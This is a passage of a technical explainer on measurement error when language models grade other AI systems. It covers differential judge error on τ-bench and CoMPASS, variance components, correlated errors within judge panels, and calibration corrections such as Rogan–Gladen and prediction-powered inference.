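Li found one clear reversal, on τ-bench, which tests agents on customer-service requests. A program checks whether the agent left the company's database in the right state. By that check, GPT-4o's success rate on the retail tasks was 9.0 points lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. When GPT-6 Sol graded the same conversations, GPT-4o scored 17.8 points higher, with a 95 percent interval from 11.8 to 24.1.

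GPT-6 Sol's J on these conversations was only 0.11, so by the formula, the true difference contributed about −1 point to the judged difference. Differential error contributed the other 19 points.

Li traced much of it to one rule. Under the written policy, an agent should not call a tool and write to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke that rule in every conversation, while GPT-4o followed it throughout 57 percent of its successful retail conversations. The database check doesn't cover the rule, but the judge was prompted to assess whether the agent had followed the policy. Over the retail and airline tasks together, GPT-6 Sol rejected 350 of Claude's successful conversations. It cited the rule in 31.7 percent of its explanations for those rejections and in none of its explanations for rejecting GPT-4o's successes.

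That one rule could account for the whole gap in rejections. The published success rates imply about 391 successful conversations for Claude and 348 for GPT-4o, so GPT-6 Sol rejected 90 percent of Claude's successes and 68 percent of GPT-4o's. Without the rejections that cited the rule, Claude's rejection rate would fall to 61 percent. This assumes that the judge would otherwise have accepted those conversations, and its explanations can't prove that.

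GPT-6 Sol was arguably right about the policy. Its verdicts are errors only if success means a correct database. A developer who needs agents to follow the rule might prefer GPT-6 Sol's standard, so the developer has to define success before anyone can measure the judge's error. The other three judges all put Claude ahead on the retail tasks but overstated its lead, at between 11.3 and 21.1 points.

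### Same ranking, different effects

Two judges can agree almost perfectly about which systems are better and still disagree about whether an experiment had an effect. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots encourage users to treat them as companions. A language model played four users in 800 conversations with eight chatbots. In some, the user increasingly treated the chatbot as a person, grew attached to it or came to depend on it. The user did none of these in the control conversations. Two judges then scored every chatbot reply from 0 to 3 on seven signs of encouragement.

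The main tests compared each of three kinds of pressure with the control, using the score for the matching behaviour. Across eight chatbots, that gave 24 comparisons.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | GPT-5.2 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Replies scored 0 | 52.4% | 8.9% |
| Mean overall score in control conversations | 0.29 | 1.21 |
| Highest chatbot average divided by lowest | 7.1 | 2.4 |
| Comparisons with a significant increase | 22 of 24 | 12 of 24 |
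| Comparisons with a negative effect | 1 of 24 | 8 of 24 |

The two judges' rankings of the eight chatbots correlated at 0.98. But ten of the 24 comparisons were significant only with Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, and seven showed a positive effect with Claude Sonnet 4 but a negative one with GPT-5.2.

The usual check on judge agreement would not have revealed this. Over all 800 conversations, the two judges' overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.80, which many researchers would accept. Much of that agreement came from the large differences between chatbots. Among conversations with the same chatbot, the correlation averaged 0.47, which is the relevant figure because each of the 24 comparisons was made within a single chatbot.

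Singh and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to a floor effect. GPT-5.2 rarely gave a 0, which raised the control scores and left less room for an increase. They suspect that it too broadly applied an instruction, meant for only some of the signs, to score ordinary empathy towards a distressed user as 1.

A raised floor explains the smaller effects better than the negative ones. The rubric may explain the negative ones, because it defines 0 as maintaining a boundary and 1 as neutral. A chat about homework contains no boundary to maintain, so 1 is a sensible score for it. If the chatbot firmly turns down a user's affection in another chat, it earns a 0, and pressure appears to lower the score. The negative effects with GPT-5.2 as judge include all three for both Claude chatbots, which resisted the pressure most. If so, the judges disagreed about what counts as zero encouragement, and GPT-5.2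 may have followed the rubric more literally. Human scores for some of the control conversations would help test this explanation.

Singh and colleagues treat the ranking as their solid result and the effect sizes as specific to the judge. That is reasonable for their data because the eight chatbots were far apart. Rankings aren't always reliable, though, since judges are more likely to disagree about the order of systems that are close.

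### How often do model labels lead to a wrong conclusion?

Social scientists face the same problem when they use a language model to label texts and then compare two groups, such as Conservative and Labour manifestos. The arithmetic is the same as for comparing two versions of a chatbot. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published research with 18 models and at least five prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about group differences, once with trusted labels, mostly from people, and again with each set of model labels.

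One study counted a conclusion as wrong if the model labels produced a significant difference where the trusted labels didn't, missed one that the trusted labels showed, or gave a significant difference the wrong sign. It reported wrong conclusions for about 31 percent of hypotheses with the strongest models tested and 50 percent with the smallest.

Neither figure is a simple share of hypotheses. Baumann and colleagues average the error rate where the trusted labels show no difference with the error rate where they show one:

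risk = (false positives + missed differences + reversed differences) / 2

A model whose labels never produced a significant result would have no false positives but would miss every real difference, so its risk, the average of the two error rates, would be 50 percent. The smallest models' risk was no lower than this.

The most common error was missing a real difference, at 31 to 59 percent depending on model size, as expected if attenuation is widespread. Even when analyses using the model labels detected a real difference with the right sign, their estimates of its size were off by 41 to 77 percent on average.

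A model's labelling performance was a weak guide to the risk. It accounted for only 8 percent of the variation that the researchers could explain, compared with 21 percent for the characteristics of the task. The formula for the judged difference suggests that this is because a single performance score pools the errors on all texts, so it can't show whether they fall more heavily on one group than the other. Two models with the same score can therefore distort a comparison by very different amounts.

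The strongest predictor of error was how close a result came to the significance threshold. Near p = 0.05, the error rate approached 70 percent. Many of these errors may be small, since a p-value that moves from 0.04 to 0.06 counts as a wrong conclusion even if the estimated difference has barely changed. The models used, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and GPT-4o, are well behind current ones, so the exact rates are probably out of date. But the researchers left out texts on which the human annotators disagreed, which made the labelling easier than it often is in practice.

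### Did a change inside the model work?

Researchers can also alter a model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations as it generates text, a method called activation steering. They often use a model judge to assess whether the text expresses the intended concept.

Steering can change the judge's error rate along with the text. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) reports that a judge could mistake words only loosely related to a concept for the concept itself. The researchers rewrote the judge prompt for "evil" and other concepts, adding examples of related ideas that shouldn't count. Suppose that no text expresses evil with or without steering, but that steering fills the text with gloomy words. If the judge wrongly flags 5 percent of the unsteered texts and 20 percent of the steered ones, steering appears to increase evil by 15 percentage points. The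 researchers point out that asking the judge for a score instead of a yes or no wouldn't necessarily help, because loosely related words can still earn partial credit.

A steered model can also appear to succeed when the grader makes no mistake. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) examines steering on multiple-choice questions, which a program grades by reading the chosen letter. Suppose researchers derive the vector from examples in which the intended answer is always option C. If the intended answer is also C in the test questions, the model may choose correctly because the vector promotes the meaning of that answer or merely because it promotes option C. Researchers can distinguish the two explanations by moving the intended answer to A without changing the vector. In the paper's experiments, steering in the model's later layers tended to follow the original option, though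 the result varied between models and tasks. A score measured only with the original lettering could therefore overstate how much the steering controls meaning.

Part of the large gain that GPT-4's grading showed for LLaMA-7B after fine-tuning (described in the first section) could also be differential error. One way to find out would be to rewrite the old and new answers in the same style, without changing their content, and then grade them.

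### Picking the winner

Developers seldom test just one change. They try several and keep the one with the best score, which creates a false improvement even if the grader has no bias. Suppose ten variants of a chatbot are equally good, and the measurement of each has a standard error of 3 points. Some will score too high by chance, and choosing the top scorer means choosing the luckiest. For normally distributed errors,

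expected lead of the winner = expected maximum of K standard normal draws × standard error

The expected maximum of ten standard normal draws is 1.54, so the winner is expected to lead the average by about 4.6 points, although its true lead is zero. Testing the winner as if it were the only variant would often make this lead look significant.

If the variants differ, picking the top scorer is still worthwhile, but its score remains too high. Suppose the true scores also have a standard deviation of 3 points. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of about 4.2 and a reliability of 0.5. The winner is expected to score 6.5 points above the average variant, but only half of that lead is real.

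*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applies this formula to Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two chatbot answers. Before Meta launched Llama 4, 27 private variants competed there, and only the top scorer's result became public. Messing used 4,676 past matches to estimate how much a developer could gain by submitting 27 equally good variants and reporting the best. With one model judge and one prompt in place of the voters, the gain is 56 points on the site's Elo scale, so the winner would seem to beat an equal rival 58 percent of the time. The gain is 45 points with human votes and 32 with an average over three judges and five prompts.

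The 56-point figure is based on the assumption that a developer can benefit from variation in the judge and prompt as well as in the sample of matches. If the organisers fix one judge and one prompt for everyone, errors that affect all variants equally cancel out, and the gain should be smaller. A variant can still gain if it happens to match that judge's biases.

Choosing among graders has the same effect as choosing among variants. Baumann and colleagues had at least 90 combinations of model and prompt for each hypothesis. For 94.4 percent of the hypotheses without a real difference, at least one combination produced a false significant one. Where there was a real difference, at least one combination hid it in 98.1 percent of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68.3 percent. Ninety independent tests with a 5 percent false-positive rate would produce at least one false positive 99 percent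 of the time, so much of the first figure is due to the number of combinations. The combinations weren't independent, but a reader who sees only the chosen grader still can't tell how many others gave a different answer.

Steering experiments often involve this kind of selection. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers most often set steering strength by trying several values and keeping the one that scores best with human or model graders. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) uses an automatic search to maximise the average of two scores from a single judge, one for the presence of the concept and one for coherence. The judge runs at temperature zero, but a search can still settle on outputs that the judge consistently overrates.

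Grading the winner again on new prompts removes the part of its lead that came from luck on the first set. In the example with ten equal variants, the winner's expected lead would drop from 4.6 points to zero. But if a variant won because the judge overrates its style, the same judge will overrate it on the new prompts too. Detecting this bias takes a different grader, so the researchers who ran the automatic search also checked their scores with two judges from other companies.

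## Which kinds of grader noise shrink with more data?

Each source of noise in a graded score shrinks only when the evaluator samples more of that source, so grading more prompts doesn't remove a judge's bias.

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out for educational tests in 1972, measures these sources separately. It treats an evaluation as a sample from all the items, judge prompts, judges and runs that the evaluator could have used. An answer may score high because the item is easy, the judge prompt encourages high scores, the judge is lenient, or that run happened to produce a high score. Combinations of sources also affect scores. For example, a judge that is strict on average may be lenient about poems, which is an item-by-judge interaction. The variance from each source or combination is called a variance component.

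To estimate the components, an evaluator runs a pilot in which every judge grades every item with every wording of the judge prompt, preferably more than once. The components then predict how much the average score would vary in a study with n items, w wordings, k judges and r runs of each:

variance of the average = V(item)/n + V(wording)/w + V(judge)/k + V(item × wording)/(n × w) + V(item × judge)/(n × k) + V(wording × judge)/(w × k) + V(run)/(n × w × k × r)

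Adding items reduces only the terms with n, the number of items, in the denominator. V(judge)/k stays the same however many items are added. More items therefore average out disagreement that varies from item to item, but not differences in raters' general leniency. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, warns that adding items does nothing if the problem is disagreement between raters, which is true of the differences in leniency but not of all disagreement.

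### One judge and a thousand items

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, with an item variance of 0.16, a judge variance of 0.004 and an item-by-judge variance of 0.02. Suppose also that there is only one wording and that each judge always gives the same item the same score. The standard deviation of average leniency across judges is then about 0.06.

| Design | Judge calls | True standard error | Usual formula |
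|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, 100 items | 100 | 0.076 | 0.042 |
| One judge, 300 items | 300 | 0.068 | 0.024 |
| One judge, 1,000 items | 1,000 | 0.065 | 0.013 |
| Three judges, 100 items each | 300 | 0.055 | 0.041 |

For one judge and 100 items, the variance is 0.16/100 + 0.004 + 0.02/100 = 0.0058, and its square root is 0.076. With 1,000 items, the first and last terms fall almost to zero, but the 0.004 does not change. Using three judges cuts that term to 0.0013, so 300 calls give a more precise estimate when split among three judges than when one judge makes them all.

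The usual formula for the standard error divides the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of the number of items. It leaves out V(judge), because one judge's scores contain no information about how another judge would have graded. The formula correctly estimates the uncertainty in the average score this judge would give across more items of the same kind. But most readers take a score to describe the chatbot, and for that purpose the formula becomes less accurate as the number of items grows. Its 95 percent interval contains the average over all items and judges about 73 percent of the time with 100 items, and 32 percent with 1,000.

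### A safety benchmark, taken apart

Messing estimated the components for AILuminate, a benchmark from the non-profit MLCommons that measures how often chatbots respond safely to hazardous requests. Three judges graded 141 responses from four chatbots. These are the largest shares of the variance in the overall safe rate:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Judge | 43.8% |
| Item, within a hazard category | 20.8% |
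| Item by judge | 16.7% |
| Wording by judge | 12.4% |

The wording of the judge prompt contributed less than 0.5 percent by itself, but much more in combination with the judge. Variation between repeated runs was large for single responses but also contributed less than 0.5 percent, because it averages out across all calls.

In this application and one on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70 percent smaller than the corrected ones, so the true uncertainty was two to three times what an evaluator would normally report. Messing also simulated studies of different sizes from Chatbot Arena matches. With one judge and one wording, 95 percent intervals contained the average over all judges and wordings reasonably often at 100 matches, but only 78 percent of the time at 2,000.

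The components can also be used to estimate how much other designs would lower the standard error, compared with using one judge and one wording for all 141 responses. Grading fewer responses with more judges would lower it by 9 percent at the same cost. Using three judges and three wordings on every response would lower it by 49 percent at 9 times the cost. Adding two more wordings and running everything eight times would lower it by only another 5 percent, at 120 times the cost of the basic design.

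These percentages come from a small data set of 141 responses to 36 prompts. About 94 percent of the responses were clearly safe, so most of the disagreement concerns a few borderline ones. Three judges are also too few to estimate precisely how much judges in general differ. If they were random draws from a normal population, the 95 percent interval for the standard deviation of judge leniency would run from about half to six times the estimate. When Messing dropped each judge in turn, the three judge-related sources still made up 68 to 83 percent of the variance, so no single judge explains the result. A different panel could still give quite different shares.

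### Judges that take turns

An evaluation can use more judges without making more calls. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) proposes that judges take turns, so that the first judge grades the first answer, the second judge grades the second, and so on. In the example with 100 items, three judges taking turns give a standard error of 0.056, which is almost as low as when all three grade every answer, with a third of the calls.

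The researchers compare three ways to spend the same number of calls. Let G be the variance between different answers that a model generates to one question, J the variance in judge leniency, E the remaining noise and K the number of judges. Apart from the variation between questions, which is the same for all three, the variances are

every judge grades each answer: (K × G + E) / calls

a random judge grades each answer: (G + J + E) / calls

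judges take turns: (G + E) / calls

Having every judge grade each answer leaves fewer calls for new answers, which multiplies G. Random assignment gives some judges more answers than others by chance, which introduces J. Rotating the judges across answers avoids both problems.

Zhu and colleagues tested this with five models that each served as both contestant and judge. They repeatedly drew samples from MT-Bench, with five calls per question, and checked whether the top model matched the full panel's choice. The top model differed in 51 percent of samples when one judge graded everything, 33 percent with random judges, 27 percent when all five graded each answer, and 20 percent with rotation. On MindEval, a set of simulated mental-health conversations, it differed in 20 percent of samples with one judge and never with the other designs.

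An evaluator who rotates items among five judges has to shuffle the items first, or one judge may receive all the questions on a topic. When two systems answer the same questions, the same judge should grade both answers to each question, so that its leniency on that question cancels in the comparison. Rotation reproduces the panel's average, including any bias that all five judges share.

### What cancels in a comparison

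According to Zhu and colleagues, the judge accounts for more than 94 percent of the variance in an MT-Bench score when one judge grades one answer per question. That share describes the absolute score of one model. The gap between two models is a different matter, as the paper's average scores for Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 show:

| Judge | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.02 | 7.91 | +0.11 |
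| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.98 | 8.81 | +0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.20 | 8.67 | −0.47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.88 | 9.71 | +0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.68 | 8.49 | +0.19 |

The score for Gemini 3 Flash varies by almost two points between judges, but four of the five judges put the gap between it and GPT-5.2 at 0.11 to 0.19. A judge's general leniency affects both scores, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Only GPT-5.2, which is scoring itself as one of the two models, treats them differently.

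The published averages for all five models imply that general leniency makes up about 60 percent of the judge variance on MT-Bench. This part would cancel when a single judge compares models. Among the three strongest models, general leniency makes up about 94 percent of the variance. The remainder still matters because its standard deviation, about 0.15 points per model, is about as large as the 0.14-point gap between the best and worst of the three.

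Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, gives the general formula. When two systems answer the same items and the same judges grade them, the item, judge and item-by-judge terms all cancel. With one wording, what remains is

variance of the gap = 2 × [V(system × item)/n + V(system × judge)/k + V(system × item × judge)/(n × k) + V(run)/(n × k × r)]

V(system × judge) measures the differential error from the previous section across a population of judges. Suppose that, of the judge variance of 0.004 in the earlier example, 0.003 is general leniency and 0.001 is different treatment of different systems. If one judge grades both systems, the judge adds √(2 × 0.001), or 0.045, to the standard error of the gap, even with unlimited items. If a different judge grades each system, the judges add √(2 × 0.004), or 0.089.

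Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, measured both kinds of reliability. Seven models scored 1,946 transcripts of company earnings calls on thirteen measures, such as sentiment and political risk. On average, differences between transcripts made up 34 percent of the variance, differences in the models' general level 33 percent, and the transcript-by-model remainder 32 percent. For an average over seven models, these shares imply

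reliability of rankings = 34.4 / (34.4 + 32.2/7) = 0.88

reliability of levels = 34.4 / [34.4 + (33.4 + 32.2)/7] = 0.79

The seven-model average reached 0.80 on ten of the thirteen measures for rankings, but on only five for levels.

| Published figure | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Messing: judge 43.8%, item by judge 16.7% | An absolute safe rate |
| Messing: usual standard errors 53 to 70% too small | Absolute averages |
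| Zhu and colleagues: judge more than 94% | One model's absolute score |
| Boustanifar and Mansouri: model 33% | Absolute levels only |
| Boustanifar and Mansouri: transcript by model 32% | Levels and rankings |
| Anand: reliability limits, below | Comparisons between systems |

The AILuminate shares are the right ones to use for a claim that a chatbot is safe 94 percent of the time. They can't show how well the same judges would compare two chatbots, because Messing pooled the responses from all four chatbots and acknowledges not separating out differences in how the judges treated each one.

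### A limit on what more items can buy

As the number of items grows, every term in the variance of the gap disappears except V(system × judge)/k. With one judge, reliability therefore can't exceed

V(system) / [V(system) + V(system × judge)]

Anand estimated this limit from about 350,000 judgments, in which judges scored systems' answers from 0 to 5. The systems were 14 models with three prompt configurations each. The study used items from three public benchmarks and from its own set, whose items were chosen because systems' scores on them differed widely.

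| Items | Limit, six current judges | Limit, all nine judges | Judges needed for 0.80 at 30 items (six / nine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.80 | 0.60 | 5 / 25 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 3 / 7 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.92 | 0.79 | 1 / 2 |
| Items chosen to separate systems | 0.93 | 0.75 | 1 / 2 |

The panel of nine includes an outdated judge, a deliberately weak one and a second copy of a model already on the panel, so Anand treats the results from the six current judges as the main ones. In those results, a single judge can reach the conventional threshold of 0.80 on three of the four sets. On MT-Bench the estimated limit is 0.798, which Anand takes to mean that a single judge would fall short with any number of items. But the 95 percent interval runs from 0.68 to 0.87, so the limit could be above or below the threshold.

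The limit also depends on which systems are compared. Telling a 2024 model from a current one is easier than ranking two current ones. With one judge, neighbouring systems in the top ten came out in the wrong order 45 to 49 percent of the time, which is close to chance, and using three judges hardly improved this.

Changing the question can raise the limit without adding judges. When Anand replaced the generic rubric with MT-Bench's own judge prompt, 10-point scale and reference answers, the number of judges needed to reach 0.80 fell from 18 to 3 on matched data. Asking judges which of two answers was better raised the limit for one judge to 0.99 (95 percent interval 0.93 to 1.00), though with only 11 systems. Judges evidently disagree less about which answer is better than about what score to give it. In pairwise comparisons, however, a system's win rate was 8.6 points higher when its answer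 came first. Even when judging both orders, one judge with 500 prompts could detect only win-rate gaps of about 10 points or more.

High reliability also doesn't guarantee agreement with people. On a set of summaries with expert ratings, increasing from one judge and 10 items to nine judges and 50 items raised reliability from 0.71 to 0.96, but rank correlation with the experts rose only from 0.60 to 0.71 and stopped rising well before the largest design.

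### Dividing a fixed number of calls

For comparisons on MT-Bench, Anand calculated how to divide a budget between items, judges and repeated runs:

| Judge calls per system | Items | Judges | Runs of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 30 | 4 | 1 |
| 360 | 60 | 6 | 1 |
| 1,080 | 108 | 10 | 1 |

Running each judge once per item was best at every budget. Repeating a judge reduces only its run-to-run noise, while adding items also reduces the noise from item sampling, and adding judges also reduces the noise from differences between judges. Repeats are still useful in a pilot, where the evaluator needs them to estimate the run-to-run noise.

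The best design depends on the task. MMLU is scored with an answer key instead of a judge, and Messing found that the questions accounted for about 80 percent of the variance, so the best plan was to use every available question before varying the prompt. Asking each question three times instead gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large. For essay scoring, *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) found that two tasks and two raters gave a reliability of 0.81 with human raters and 0.71 with AI raters. An evaluator who copied a design from human grading would therefore get less reliable AI scores than expected.

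### How many judges is a panel worth?

Extra judges help less if they make the same mistakes. Suppose the errors of k judges all have variance V and every pair of judges has errors that correlate at r. The variance of the panel's average error is

V × [1 + (k − 1) × r] / k

Independent judges would reach the same variance with a smaller panel, whose size is the effective number of judges:

effective number = k / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

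Five judges whose errors correlate at 0.5 are equivalent to 5/3, or about 1.7, independent judges. With correlation r, a panel of any size is equivalent to at most 1/r independent judges, which is 2 in this case.

Three studies from 2026 have measured r. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine judges from seven model families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their verdicts with the majority label of 100 people. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, used pairs of chatbot answers with a known better answer. *SynthAVE* (2026) used judges to check product data for online shops.

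| Panel | Judges | Mean error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven model families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Combinations of model and prompt (*SynthAVE*) | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Five small open models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Three Gemini models (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

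Judges from different companies don't necessarily make independent errors. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, but Kohli found almost no difference between the two, and the most similar pair in that study was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Running the same model through a second provider adds even less independence. In Anand's study, the two copies differed in how they treated systems by only 1 to 5 percent as much as distinct models did.

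The most accurate judges had the most strongly correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had already found this pattern on multiple-choice questions. Faulty reference labels may account for some of it. Suppose three judges each err independently on 5 percent of pairs, but 3 percent of the labels are wrong. Each judge will appear to be 92 percent accurate, and their apparent errors will correlate at 0.33, because all three will usually appear wrong on the mislabelled pairs. The three frontier judges had similar accuracy, at 91 to 93 percent. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping labels at random barely changed r, but they report this for the ten small judges, which make so many real errors that a few wrong labels would have little effect.

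Ambiguous items could have a similar effect in Kohli's data, because a defensible minority reading is scored as an error. But the nine judges still counted as only 2.7 on the 179 sentence pairs where at least 80 percent of people chose the same label.

When judges share errors, their unanimity is weaker evidence that they are right. All nine of Kohli's judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 sentence pairs and were wrong on 9.1 percent of those. Independent judges with the same error rates would have been wrong on about 0.02 percent. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three model judges graded 92 medical items that another grading model had misjudged. They repeated its wrong verdict 55.8 percent of the time, about twice the baseline rate of 27.5 percent.

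A panel may also be no more accurate than its best member. On three sets of sentences, Kohli's panel was right 72.0, 77.7 and 88.7 percent of the time, while the best single judge was right 71.8, 84.2 and 91.2 percent of the time. The comparison favors the single judge, because Kohli picked it with the same labels used to measure its accuracy. The panel in *SynthAVE* beat all of its members. Panels are most useful to an evaluator who has no labels and so can't tell which judge is best.

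The effective number doesn't predict accuracy either. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six frontier judges, the effective number doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, but the majority was right on 91.5 percent of pairs, compared with 93.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. The small models' errors were more independent but also much more frequent.

Shared errors also invalidate a common significance test, which counts ten judges' verdicts on 100 pairs as 1,000 independent observations. Hossain and colleagues compared this pooled test with one that counts each pair once. For one category of prompts, the pooled test was significant in 79 percent of samples and the pair-based test in 52 percent. One set of answers was better according to the labels, so the extra significant results were not false discoveries. But the pooled test understated the variance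 by a factor of 2.85. If two systems were equally good and the votes were just as correlated, it would declare a difference about 25 percent of the time instead of the intended 5 percent.

The effective number describes errors that vary from item to item. Even if every judge makes the same errors, they average out over more items as long as the errors favor neither system. But if every judge prefers one system's style, the false gap between the systems remains with any number of items, judges and runs. The variance components will not show this gap, because the judges agree.

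## Can a small set of trusted labels correct a noisy grader?

To detect a bias that every judge shares, evaluators have to compare verdicts with labels they trust more than any judge. Such labels are expensive, so they usually cover only a calibration set, often a few hundred answers, which the judge also grades. The judge alone grades the rest. Several methods use the calibration set to correct the judge's results, and they fail in different circumstances.

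### Undoing the judge's errors

The judged rate equals J times the true rate, plus the false-positive rate. Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / J

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the running example, the judge flagged 27 percent of the first chatbot's answers, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80. The corrected rate is (0.27 + 0.80 − 1)/0.70 = 0.07/0.70, or 10 percent, which is the true rate.

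The result depends heavily on the measured specificity. If the calibration set had put it at 0.83, the corrected rate would be 14 percent, and at 0.77 it would be 6 percent. An interval that reflects only the number of answers the judge graded is therefore too narrow. Lee and colleagues use one that includes the uncertainty in both sets:

variance = [judged rate × (1 − judged rate)/n + (1 − true rate)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + true rate² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / J²

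Here n is the number of answers that only the judge graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of clean and bad answers in the calibration set. Lee and colleagues also add one success and one failure to each calibration count, which makes the interval more accurate in small samples.

With 1,000 judged answers and a calibration set of 100 clean and 100 bad ones, the corrected rate in the example is 10 percent, plus or minus about 11 points. Uncertainty about the specificity contributes 86 percent of the variance. The uncorrected interval is narrower, 27 percent plus or minus 3 points, but excludes the true rate. In simulations by Lee and colleagues with the same sample sizes, uncorrected intervals almost never contained the true rate, except at the few rates where the judge's two kinds of error nearly cancel. Corrected intervals contained it about 95 percent of the time.

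Dividing the labels differently can shorten the interval. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten answers of each kind first, then using the estimated error rates to choose the split:

m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/judged rate − 1) × √[(1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity)]

For 200 labels, the rule gives 159 clean answers and 41 bad ones, with a margin of 9.0 points. The rule is an approximation for nearly perfect judges. Minimising the variance formula directly gives 185 clean answers and 15 bad ones, with a margin of 8.7 points. A random sample of 200 answers would contain about 180 clean and 20 bad ones, and its margin is also 8.7 points. When the behaviour is rare, a balanced calibration set is therefore worse than a random one for this purpose.

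### When the labels are better on their own

An evaluator with labels for 200 randomly chosen answers could also ignore the judge and report the share of those answers labelled bad. In the example, this estimate has a margin of error of 4.2 points, less than half that of the Rogan–Gladen correction.

Lee and colleagues calculated when the correction is more precise than the labels alone, assuming unlimited judge verdicts. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 0.854, and at that value the correction only matches the precision of the labels alone, at a true rate of 50 percent. If both are 0.90, the correction is more precise for true rates between 17 and 83 percent. On votes from Chatbot Arena, they found that none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough for the correction to improve on the labels alone, although stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6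 came closer. On AlpacaEval, an easier test, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the trusted labels and uses the judge to adjust them. Suppose experts label 200 randomly chosen answers and, by luck, find 24 bad ones, or 12 percent. The judge flags 57 of those 200 answers (28.5 percent) and 27 percent of the 1,000 unlabelled ones. The labelled answers therefore seem slightly worse than the rest, and PPI lowers the estimate by the difference:

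PPI estimate = labelled rate + (judged rate on unlabelled answers − judged rate on labelled answers)

This gives 12 + (27 − 28.5) = 10.5 percent. But the judge makes many false alarms, so much of the 1.5-point difference could be chance. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the adjustment by a weight λ:

PPI++ estimate = labelled rate + λ × (judged rate on unlabelled answers − judged rate on labelled answers)

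With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the weight that minimises the variance. For n unlabelled and m labelled answers, it can be written as

λ = [n / (n + m)] × true rate × (1 − true rate) × J / [judged rate × (1 − judged rate)]

In the example λ is 0.27, so the estimate is 12 − 0.27 × 1.5, or 11.6 percent. It is further from the true 10 percent than the PPI estimate in this one sample, but it varies less from sample to sample:

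| Method, with 200 random labels and 1,000 other answers | 95 percent margin |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | ±8.7 points |
| PPI | ±6.2 points |
| Labels alone | ±4.2 points |
| PPI++ | ±3.8 points |

Of the three corrections, only PPI++ gives a better estimate than the trusted labels alone, and the gain is small. The judge's 1,000 verdicts help about as much as 46 extra labels would. According to Li, unlimited verdicts would multiply the effective number of labels by 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between verdicts and labels. In the example ρ is 0.47, so the 200 labels can never be worth more than about 258 labels without a judge. If the judge had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95 and half the answers were bad, the limit would be more than five times the number of labels.

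Chen and colleagues prove that PPI has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples when the labelled answers are drawn at random from the same pool as the rest. They also show that, for binary labels, PPI++ with the best λ has the lowest variance any standard estimator can reach.

### What has to stay the same

Rogan–Gladen has an advantage over PPI when the calibration set is not a random sample. Suppose an evaluator builds one with equal numbers of bad and clean answers, and the judge flags 55 percent of them, 5 points too many. PPI would subtract those 5 points from the 27 percent judged rate, giving 22 percent, more than double the true rate of 10 percent. Rogan–Gladen would still give 10 percent, because it uses the judge's error rates on bad and clean answers separately. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations where the calibration set's true rate differed from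 the test set's.

This advantage depends on the judge having the same sensitivity and specificity in both sets. If they vary with a known feature such as length, Lee and colleagues suggest correcting short and long answers separately and then averaging the results, which requires enough labels for each group. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) also uses estimated error rates, but to adjust a hypothesis test. This is useful when a developer only needs to know whether a system meets a required standard.

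The Rogan–Gladen correction also works for more than two grades, using a table of how often the judge gives each grade to answers of each true grade. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that avoided extreme scores when grading 1,000 papers on a six-point scale. The judge gave "weak accept" to about 312 papers when 250 deserved it, and the correction reduced the count to about 265. But the standard error rose from 2.4 to 11.8 papers because the correction had to estimate many more error rates from the same 200 labels.

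### Borrowing another system's calibration

Developers often have labels for an old version of a system but none for the new one. They can use the Rogan–Gladen correction with the judge's error rates from the old version, but only if the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on both versions.

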